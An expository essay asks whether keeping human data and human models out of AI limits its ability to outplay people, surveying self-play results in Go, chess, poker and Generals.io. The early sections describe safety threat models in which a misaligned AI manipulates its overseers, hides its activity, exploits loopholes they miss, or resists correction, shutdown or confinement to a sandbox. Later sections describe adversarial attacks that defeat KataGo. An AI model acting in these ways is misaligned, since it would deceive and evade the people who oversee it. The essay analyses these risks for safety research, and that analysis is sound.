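# Whether excluding human data limits an AI's ability to outplay people

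## The proposal to keep human models out of an AI, and the argument from games

AI developers rely heavily on human data, meaning records of what people do or say. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and some driving software learns from the logs of human drivers. Systems trained this way often develop a human model, an internal part that predicts how people in particular will act, think or respond. Human models make an AI more useful because they help it work out what its users want. They may also make it more dangerous, since a system that can predict people is better able to deceive them.

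For this reason several writers on AI safety have proposed building powerful AI without human models. In the usual version, developers would confine the system to one field, such as physics or engineering, and keep human data out of its training. Part of the appeal is that such a domain-restricted AI should have difficulty outplaying people, meaning getting a better result than they do in a contest. But some game-playing programs have beaten the best human players after training only against artificial opponents, which suggests that a system may not need to study people to defeat them.

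### Three versions of the proposal

Kumar and Garrabrant made the general case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), a post on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They observed that much safety research tries to give an AI good goals indirectly, by having it learn them from what people say, do or approve of, and that the AI acquires a human model in the process. They worried about what else the AI could do with that model, and urged researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without one.

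Manipulation is the danger most relevant to games. If a bug left an AI with goals its makers did not intend, it might break into systems they believed secure, hide its activity from them or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model makes all of this much easier, because the AI can use it to infer which mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond. They write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small mistake in designing a system to understand people could therefore produce one that uses this understanding against them.

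A less obvious danger is that human models can make tests less reliable. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Its makers test it on data from invented cities, and the designs look good. This is fair evidence that the designs are good if the AI has no human model, but an AI with one may have fitted its designs to human approval, which is all the test measures. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so that the mark becomes a poorer guide to what the student knows.

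Their other reasons are more speculative. A programming error, such as a reversed sign, could do more harm in an AI whose goals refer to human preferences than in one whose goals concern something abstract like puzzles. Hostile parties could threaten things people value to extort concessions from an AI that cares about them. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such a model "mind crime". A system that predicts goal-directed creatures may also develop goal-directed parts of its own, although Kumar and Garrabrant think that human models raise this risk only slightly.

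They mention theorem proving and atomically precise manufacturing as examples of work that needs no human model. They concede that it is not obvious how people would use success at such tasks to create a better future, and they do not present their arguments as decisive.

An earlier version of the idea comes from Arbital, an online reference site with many pages on AI alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals match what people want). Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a restricted kind of "genie", an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie could not model the minds of people or other AIs in more detail than a list of approved, simple models allows. The restriction is meant to stop the AI from manipulating its programmers and to avoid mind crime, both when the AI models people and in its own internal workings. It should also keep the AI from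 reasoning about distant superintelligences or alien civilisations, and make it somewhat harder for the AI to improve itself.

Arbital outlines two ways to build such a system. In one, the AI can modify itself, but it detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and then uses only the approved models. In the other, the AI does not improve itself, and its designers choose its capabilities carefully so that it never becomes very good at modelling people. Either system could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. Arbital suggests that this would be enough for some achievements that would change the world's situation, though the restriction would also rule out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people value.

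Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, adapted the idea to present-day machine learning in a proposal called STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it considers nothing outside this sandbox. Hubinger expects that the model would not be able to trick people "to nearly the same extent" as one with complex models of human behaviour. He adds that it may be easier to keep such a model from developing aims of its own, since modelling an agent such as a person makes a system more likely to become agent-like.

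He has in mind uses such as protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. He thinks the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI, and that they might give the developer a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning more general systems. STEM AI could not do that alignment work, because its safety depends on not thinking about people.

### What "excluding human data" can mean

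These proposals differ in what they remove. "Excluding human data" can mean removing the human examples a system learns from, the models of humans it contains, or everything it knows about people.

An AI trained with *no human examples* never sees records of people playing, driving or talking during training. Many game-playing agents meet this condition. According to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about security, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, learned chess without any data from human games. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that was trained only on wins and losses against itself. An agent that meets this condition might still form expectations about people after training, for instance while playing against them.

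*No human model inside the system.* Here the restriction applies to what the system represents, whatever it learned from. The behaviorist genie is an example, with an exception for the approved simple models. Leaving out human examples is one way to do this. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a virtual environment, which a program generates by rule, is significantly less likely to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video. Still, a system can meet one restriction without meeting the other. A programmer could write a crude theory of human psychology into a system that has never seen a human example. Developers could also train a system on human records and then try to remove whatever part of it predicts people.

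One version of the restriction would leave a system with no knowledge of what people are like and no way to work it out. STEM AI leans in this direction, since its model should consider only its technical problems. Yudkowsky (2015) explains in *Epistemic exclusion* that such a restriction is hard to achieve because most facts are linked to many others. His example is an AI built to predict everything in the world very well except the contents of a particular basement. It would probably construct something that was not officially a model of the basement but did the same job, because it would need this to predict everything else. Similarly, a good mathematician who can multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1) could hardly remain ignorant of whether 333 is prime. Yudkowsky allows that an imperfect exclusion might be good enough in practice. Kumar and Garrabrant point to a similar problem, since a transit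 system exists for people to use and even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

In most of the game experiments, excluding human data means removing human examples. In the safety proposals, this removal is a way to keep models of humans out of the AI. Researchers can control exactly which data a game-playing agent sees, but it is much harder to establish what the agent has learned to represent.

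### Ways of outplaying a person

A player can get the better of someone through stronger play, by exploiting that person's habits, or by persuasion.

Stronger play means choosing moves that would be good against anybody. A chess program that calculates further ahead than its opponent needs no information about who the opponent is.

Exploiting habits means departing from generally good play to profit from how one particular opponent behaves. In rock-paper-scissors, let a win count as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everyone. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and game theorists call such a pair of strategies an equilibrium. If a person instead plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the random player still only breaks even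 on average. A player who always chooses paper against that person wins half of the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round.

Always choosing paper is the best response to this person, meaning the strategy that scores highest against their way of playing. It is also risky, because an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every time. A strategy's exploitability is the most an opponent could gain against it. In this game, exploitability is 1 per round for always choosing paper, 1/4 for the person who favours rock, and 0 for the random player.

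Persuasion changes what another person believes, wants or agrees to, usually through communication. For example, a player in a war game might promise an ally peace so that the ally leaves a border undefended. Kumar and Garrabrant's account of manipulation also covers exploiting people's habits. An AI could do this by foreseeing which loophole its overseers will miss, and it may never need to send them a message.

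### Training without human opponents

In self-play, an agent learns by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. It may begin with random moves. After each batch of games, the training algorithm makes choices that led to wins more likely and choices that led to losses less likely. Because its opponents improve along with it, the agent keeps facing opponents of roughly its own strength. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) traces the method to TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that IBM researchers developed in 1992. *TStarBot-X* (2020) explains that once the algorithm has picked an opponent for a game, the agent can treat that opponent as part of its environment, so ordinary methods for training a single agent apply.

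DeepMind illustrates a well-known weakness of self-play with rock-paper-scissors. An agent that favours rock learns to play paper, which beats its current strategy. The next version learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. Each version beats the last, but the agent makes no progress because it forgets how to beat older versions.

Fictitious self-play addresses this by training the agent against a mixture of all its previous versions. If the history contains one version that plays rock, the best response is paper. Once the history holds one rock and three papers, the best response is scissors, with an average gain of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 against 1/4 for paper. As the history grows, the shares of the three options approach a third each, which is the equilibrium. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, note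 that the mixture converges to an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In practice the agent wastes much of its time on old versions too weak to teach it anything, a problem that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes in training drones. A prioritised variant therefore picks difficult opponents more often.

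League training goes further and sets the agent against a population of different agents, some of which have the sole task of finding weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues developed it for AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Their league had three kinds of member:

- Main agents try to beat everyone. They play against themselves and against past members of the league, and they meet the opponents that trouble them more often.
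- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents and look for flaws in them.
- League exploiters play against all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so that they would discover new specialist strategies instead of refining old ones. DeepMind compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing that player's flaws, rather than by trying to beat every possible opponent. The league had twelve agents in training and stored almost 900 distinct players over 44 days.

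All of this helps diversify the opponents an agent faces. An agent that has met only one style of play may fail against another, however well it does against the first. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes how researchers extend the approach to games with more than two players and to games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Opponent diversity does not depend on human data. A league can consist entirely of agents that have never seen a human game, or it can start from human replays, as AlphaStar's did.

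### The argument from games

Garrabrant has himself used games to show that AI without human models is possible. In a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which Bensinger (2021), in *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, published, he remarked that one can make a Go program that does not model humans, and he thought it plausible that methods close to self-play could also produce a system that does physics. But a Go program of this kind also beats people. This second fact is the starting point of an argument against relying on the exclusion of human data for safety:

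1. Agents trained only against artificial opponents beat people.
2. A domain-restricted AI could gain strategic skill in the same way.
3. Skill gained in games carries over to the conflicts that matter for safety.

Conclusion: excluding human data removes little strategic capability.

Premise 1 is a claim about experiments, and whether it is true may depend on the game and on how the agent outplays people. An agent could play a game better than people and have no skill in persuasion. Premise 2 is about training, and requires something in the development of, say, an engineering AI to do what artificial opponents do for a Go program. Premise 3 is about transfer from a game with fixed rules to conflicts such as people trying to correct the AI, shut it down or keep it inside its sandbox.

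The conclusion is only about strategic capability. Someone who accepted it could still favour excluding human data for the sake of independent testing or to avoid mind crime.

The evidence on premise 1 begins with Go, poker and Generals.io, where agents trained without human data have faced strong players. Work on the Go program KataGo and on chess at odds (in which one side starts with fewer pieces) is about exploiting mistakes. The evidence from StarCraft II and the team game Dota 2 is about what human players contributed to the agents' strength. Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, adds cooperation and, for Meta's agent Cicero, conversation with people. In the cooperative games Overcooked and Hanabi, an agent must work with a human partner, and in simulated driving it must share the road with human drivers.

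## Beating people without human data in Go, poker and Generals.io

The premise that agents can beat people after training only against artificial opponents is easiest to explain for two-player zero-sum games. Such a game has a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent, if neither side has a built-in advantage or the players take turns having it. The rules alone determine this strategy, so a program can look for it without knowing anything about people.

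### The minimax guarantee

Suppose that one player uses strategy x, the opponent uses strategy y, and u(x, y) is the first player's average winnings. For every x there is some y that does the most damage. The minimax strategy is the x for which this worst result is highest. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that, when both players may randomise,

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)] = v

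In a two-player zero-sum game, the first player can guarantee an average payoff of at least v, called the value of the game, and a good enough opponent can prevent them from getting more. The opponent's own value is −v. If the game is the same for both players, as in rock-paper-scissors, their values must be equal, so v = 0. Every equilibrium strategy is also a minimax strategy, so it secures at least v for the first player against any opponent. Human play enters the calculation only as some of the opponent's possible strategies. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) starts from this guarantee.

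For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors a win with rock earns 2 points from the loser and any other win earns 1. If a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent earns an average of 2s − p per round by always playing rock, r − s by always playing paper, and p − 2r by always playing scissors. The player avoids losing on average if none of these is above zero. That requires 2s ≤ p ≤ 2r ≤ 2s, so r and s are equal and p is twice as large. The equilibrium strategy is therefore rock 1/4, paper 1/2, scissors 1/4. Paper is the most common choice because it beats rock, which earns double when it wins. This strategy averages 0 points against each of the three moves, and therefore against any mix of them.

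A guarantee of 0 is not much use to a player who wants to win, but rock-paper-scissors is unusual in having no bad moves. Suppose we add a fourth move, a blunder, that loses 1 point against each of the others. The table shows the winnings of the player who chooses the row.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Blunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
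| **Scissors** | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Blunder** | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The equilibrium strategy stays the same, since nobody gains by blundering. Against a person who plays rock 90% of the time and blunders the other 10%, the equilibrium player earns 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points per round and needs no information about that person. A player who knows the habit always chooses paper and earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.0. Modeling this opponent therefore adds 0.9 points per round, but the paper player gives up the equilibrium strategy's guarantee of at least breaking even on average.

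The equilibrium player gains from a person's blunders but not from their habit of favoring rock. How well an equilibrium strategy does against people therefore depends on how often they make moves that are simply bad. Brown and Sandholm (2019) point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that in complex games it can be hard even to work out how to tie against an equilibrium strategy. A long game of Go gives a person far more chances to go wrong than one round of rock-paper-scissors, so a program can win by a wide margin without exploiting a particular opponent's habits.

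### How self-play approaches the guarantee

Self-play is a natural way to look for an equilibrium strategy. If two copies of an agent reach a point where each is playing the best response to the other, they have found an equilibrium. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves this for agents that always best-respond to their opponent's latest strategy.

But training may never settle. The same work gives an example in which agents of this kind keep changing forever, even though both players can see everything that has happened. The example depends on a player whose replies are good only in the positions that the current opponent reaches. Games with hidden information, such as poker, are harder still. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* contrasts them with games like Go and chess, for which self-play provably converges. In poker, plain self-play can cycle through strategies and leave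 an agent with one that is easily exploited.

Better algorithms can keep self-play from going in circles. *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents one for a broad class of two-player zero-sum games that includes Go. It measures how far each version of the agent falls short against the opponent best able to beat it. The total shortfall over T games grows roughly as √T, so playing a hundred times as many games cuts the average shortfall to about a tenth. Proofs of this kind do not cover the large neural networks that play Go at a professional level, so how close those networks come to an equilibrium has to be tested by experiment.

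### Go, from human games to none

DeepMind's first successful Go programs learned from people. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist had found hand-written rules that worked, and programs had to learn it from databases of games or, later, from self-play. The original AlphaGo began with a neural network trained to predict human experts' moves, which DeepMind then improved through self-play. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui. In March 2016 a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

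*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that used no human games. Its neural network started with random settings. For any position, the network gave a probability for each possible move and a forecast of who would win.

The program chose its moves by looking ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations, each following a line of play through moves that the network rated as likely, that had turned out well so far or that the search had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the network evaluated it, and the search used the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. After the simulations, the program favoured the moves the search had visited most often, which were usually much stronger than the ones the network would have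 picked alone.

Training made the network more like the search. For each position from a finished game, the algorithm adjusted the network to reduce the quantity

(z − f)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises bad forecasts, where z is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and f is the network's forecast. The second term, summed over all moves, penalises the network for disagreeing with the search, where π is the search's probability for a move and p is the network's. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's settings θ, and c sets how strongly. A better network made the search stronger, which in turn gave the network better examples to learn from.

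The first version trained for about three days on 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. A larger version trained for about 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues saw none of the cycling or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect.

DeepMind then extended the method to other games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate copy of their program AlphaZero for each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, with almost identical settings. Each copy was given the rules and started from random play. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo in less than two, though it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate its games. The table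 gives the results of the main matches, each of 100 games.

| Program | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100 | – | 0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89 | – | 11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |

AlphaGo Master is the most informative of these opponents. It used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but started its training from human games, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017. Its defeat suggests that human data did not help in the long run, but the comparison is imperfect because Master also used hand-designed features of the position, which may have held it back.

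Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves of strong human players, and it chose the same move as the human in 60.4% of the positions in its main test set. At first this network played better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours, despite remaining worse at predicting both the moves and the outcomes of professional games. The human-trained network was not improved through self-play, so this result does not rule out that human examples could be a useful starting point.

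AlphaGo Zero's designers gave it the rules, a scoring method and a network suited to a square grid, and they used the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. None of this describes how people play, yet the program rediscovered several standard corner sequences that human professionals use, and later preferred previously unknown variations. AlphaZero also found the twelve most common human chess openings by itself. A system can therefore behave like people because both have found good solutions to the same problem.

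Most of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching through possible future moves. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with this search and 3,055 when it played whichever move its network gave the highest probability. A 200-point Elo lead means winning about 75% of games.

AlphaGo Zero played its matches against programs, so the evidence that it outplays people is indirect. It beat AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten Lee Sedol. This inference can fail in a non-transitive game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as one where A can beat B, and B can beat C, without A beating C. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. AlphaGo Zero's margins were as large as 100–0, so it is hard to doubt that it would beat a professional who played normally. It might still lose to a person looking for a particular weakness, since people have found one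 in KataGo, a later self-taught Go program.

### Generals.io

In Go, both players see the whole board and have time to think. Generals.io is a fast online game with hidden information and a public ranking of human players, so it is a more direct test of whether a self-taught agent can beat people.

In Generals.io, each player starts with a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the opponent's general. A base produces one army unit every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Players can also capture castles, which produce units as bases do, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units. Both players move at the same time, every half second. They see only their own cells and those next to them, along with a scoreboard of each side's total land and army. Players can fake an attack on one side of the map while sending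 an army through unseen territory on the other.

Straka and colleagues trained their agent for seven days on four graphics processors. The network began with random settings and controlled both players. Its only reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, at the end of games that lasted about 730 turns on average. The researchers left out three common aids:

- *Human demonstrations.* The agent did not learn from recordings of people playing.
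- *Reward shaping.* It got no extra points for gaining land or building a larger army, which would have built human ideas about good play into the reward.
- *A population of opponents.* It played only against its current self, without a league or a store of earlier versions.

The early stages of training did have to be easier. An agent that moves at random almost never finds a distant general, so it would almost never win and would have nothing to learn from. At first, the two generals were only 2 to 6 cells apart. Once the agent won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, the distance increased in five stages until it was 17 to 28 cells.

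The finished agent played on the public ladder for two months, from April to June 2026. It was first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 ranked games, or 82.5%. Against people rated 100 or more, the top of the ladder, it won 69.6%. Its record against the two highest-rated humans, counted until September, was 189 wins and 67 losses against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as the best player of all time, and 32 wins and 18 losses against shimatetsu.

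The case for calling the agent the strongest Generals.io player is good but weaker than the case in Go. Mithraaaa won about a quarter of the games against it. The ten weekly standings are one continuous record, so they are not ten separate tests. Straka and colleagues also recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 ranked games under six different settings, and the agent came first under all of them. Among players with at least 100 games, the confidence that no one else was as strong exceeded 95% in five of the six settings. It was between 65% and 72% in the sixth, which assumed that ratings become less certain while a player is inactive. Part of the lead may be due to speed, since the agent needed about 32 milliseconds to choose a move, while a person has half a second to see the board, think and act.

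It is harder to judge what human data would have added. An earlier bot called zero v3 had used all three of the omitted aids, including training on expert players' replays, and had reached only the top 25. The new agent beat it 22–1, and the one loss was due to a connection failure. But the two systems also differed in network design and amount of training, and the researchers did not train the new agent with human replays for comparison.

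Straka and colleagues did test reward shaping in Generals.io. After 24 hours of training, agents with shaped rewards were about 150 Elo points ahead of agents that learned only from wins and losses, but after 48 hours the lead was about 90 points. They suspect it would shrink further with more training. If so, the human knowledge in the shaped reward mostly saved computing time. No one has tested whether human replays would do the same in Generals.io.

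The agent's success without a varied set of opponents is surprising because researchers often treat a league or a pool of old versions as essential. The agent's developers deployed an average of the network's settings over roughly the last thousand rounds of training instead of the final settings, which may have partly made up for the lack of such a pool. They think the average keeps some ability to deal with styles of play that the latest version no longer meets. It consistently beat the unaveraged version, though by only 32 Elo points at the end of training. The training also rewarded the agent for keeping its choices varied, which discouraged it from settling on one narrow strategy too soon.

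Straka and colleagues trained an agent against itself and found that part of its network seemed to track where the hidden enemy general was. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, that part's attention peaked on the correct 3-by-3 block in 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. They caution that this does not prove the agent uses the information. If it does, the agent has learned to infer an opponent's position from limited evidence, a useful skill against people, without studying how people play.

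### Six-player poker

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook's AI laboratory, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players may bet any amount up to all their chips. The six-player game is still zero-sum, but the minimax guarantee does not hold with more than two players.

Brown and Sandholm use the Lemonade Stand Game to show why following an equilibrium can fail with more than two players. Several players each choose a spot on a ring, and each wants to be as far as possible from the others. They are in equilibrium when they are evenly spaced, but there are infinitely many ways to space them evenly. If each player works out a different equilibrium and takes the corresponding place, the result will probably not be an equilibrium. For the same reason, a player in six-player poker can follow an equilibrium strategy and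 still lose. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

Brown and Sandholm therefore stopped seeking a theoretical guarantee and aimed to beat strong human players consistently in practice. Pluribus first computed a general plan for the whole game, called the blueprint, by playing against copies of itself, without records of play by people or earlier programs. It used a form of counterfactual regret minimisation, starting with random play. After each practice hand, it reviewed one player's decisions and calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done. It added up these differences over time as "regret" and came to choose actions with high regret more often.

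To make the problem manageable, the program treated similar hands as the same and considered between 1 and 14 bet sizes at each decision. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices of the time.

During a game, Pluribus followed the blueprint mainly in the first of the four betting rounds, then searched for a better plan for its exact situation. It could not search to the end of the hand, so it had to assume how play would continue beyond the point where it stopped. If it had assumed one fixed continuation, it might have chosen a plan that an opponent could easily exploit, like always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. It therefore allowed each player to continue in any of four ways: by following the blueprint, or a version of it that leaned towards folding, calling or raising. To do well in this search, a plan had to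 hold up against opponents who could change their style.

Before acting, Pluribus also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold. A player who bets only with excellent cards reveals them by betting, so Pluribus balanced its strategy to make its bets reveal little. None of these precautions required information about how people play, and Pluribus did not adapt to its human opponents' habits.

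Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two ways. In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The 13 professionals who took part had each won at least $1 million at poker, and were offered $50,000 in prizes for playing well. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, here $100, so Pluribus won about $4.80 per hand. Brown and Sandholm used a statistical method to remove much of the luck from the results, and describe the win rate as very high for the game.

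In the second experiment, two professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. They could not work together against the human because no copy had information about who its opponents were.

Both results were statistically significant on a one-sided test, with p-values of 0.028 and 0.014, but the size of the advantage is much less certain. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about −1 to 97 for the first experiment and from about 3 to 62 for the second. Together, the results are good evidence that Pluribus was better than these players, though luck plays a much larger part in 10,000 hands of poker than in 100 games of Go.

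The first experiment also gave the professionals some chance to look for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, write that they made no effort to disguise which player was Pluribus. Its win rate stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which they take as a sign that the humans did not find an exploitable flaw. But the players had only those days to look for one, during play and without software to help them.

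Brown and Sandholm do not claim to have a theory of why this worked. They credit self-play combined with search, and call the limited-depth search the most important advance because it cut the computing required by a factor of probably 100,000 or more. Some mathematical guarantees still hold with more than two players. Over many rounds of training, their basic method does as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight. It also eliminates any action that is worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, such as the blunder in the example above. These guarantees are much weaker than a guarantee of not losing, but they may be enough against people who make mistakes.

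*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* may explain the rest. It proves that strategies learned through self-play carry over to unfamiliar opponents if a game with many players is close enough to a set of separate two-player zero-sum games. Poker may be close to this, because most players usually fold early and many hands end as a contest between two people. The rules also forbid alliances. In seven-player Diplomacy, which depends on alliances, agents trained by self-play alone do badly when they play with people.

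## KataGo, odds chess and the exploitation of mistakes

A minimax strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, but it is not designed to exploit an opponent's habits. A trained agent only approximates such a strategy, so it has exploitable habits of its own. For example, researchers found a way to beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional, and people then learned to do the same. In odds chess, programs that start without one of their pieces beat grandmasters, which would be impossible if grandmasters made no mistakes.

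### How the attack on KataGo works

KataGo is a free Go program that learns by self-play and chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent for it, called the adversary. The adversary started with random network settings and played about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It first played early versions that did not search ahead, and moved on to a stronger one whenever it won often enough.

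KataGo's search, as in ordinary self-play, assumes that the opponent chooses moves as KataGo would. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could query that network for its move in any position, but they did not use its internal settings. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead very little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass when doing so could make it lose. They then trained a new adversary, which found a more serious weakness.

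In Go, touching stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary captures a group that forms a closed loop, so the method is known as the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game:

1. The adversary plays poorly from the start, and before move 10 KataGo's forecast gives itself a better than 90% chance of winning.
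2. From move 20, the adversary builds a small group that looks doomed. KataGo's stones surround it and join up into a loop.
3. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounds the loop from the outside.
4. Until move 189, KataGo could save the loop with simple moves that someone who had played for a few months might find. It plays elsewhere, and the adversary captures the loop.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary gained an average of 0.973 − 0.027 ≈ 0.95 per game. KataGo's exploitability was therefore at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1, which is the exploitability of a player who always chooses paper in rock-paper-scissors.

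More search helps KataGo, but not enough to prevent most of its losses. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. When Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion simulations in each of five positions where it had made its losing mistake, it chose a losing move in all five.

The adversary beats KataGo but plays Go poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Go is therefore non-transitive, like rock-paper-scissors.

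### What people achieved with it

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, a version of KataGo set up by someone else. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several more top programs.

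However, people needed a computer to discover the weakness. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this flaw before. They report that the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs that it had never trained against. The human expert did better than the adversary against unfamiliar programs, presumably because he understood the idea and could adapt it.

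### Attempts to defend KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had won none of 400 games against a new version that used 1,600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games with a slightly different cyclic attack.

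Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and also tested two other defences. In the first of these, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then the adversary against the new KataGo in each of nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board mainly through small neighbouring patches, with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The table gives the win rates of cyclic adversaries trained against each program.

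| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
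| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 2023 and 2024 figures for KataGo come from different adversaries, and Wang and colleagues stopped the 2023 one early because of a conference deadline. The rise between those years therefore does not mean that the defence made KataGo weaker.

Each defence worked against the attacks the program had already faced. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train that version, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations per move. This adversary won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder. The December 2023 version also had a weakness unrelated to loops. It would give away two stones for no reason, and an adversary that provoked this won 91% of games at 512 simulations.

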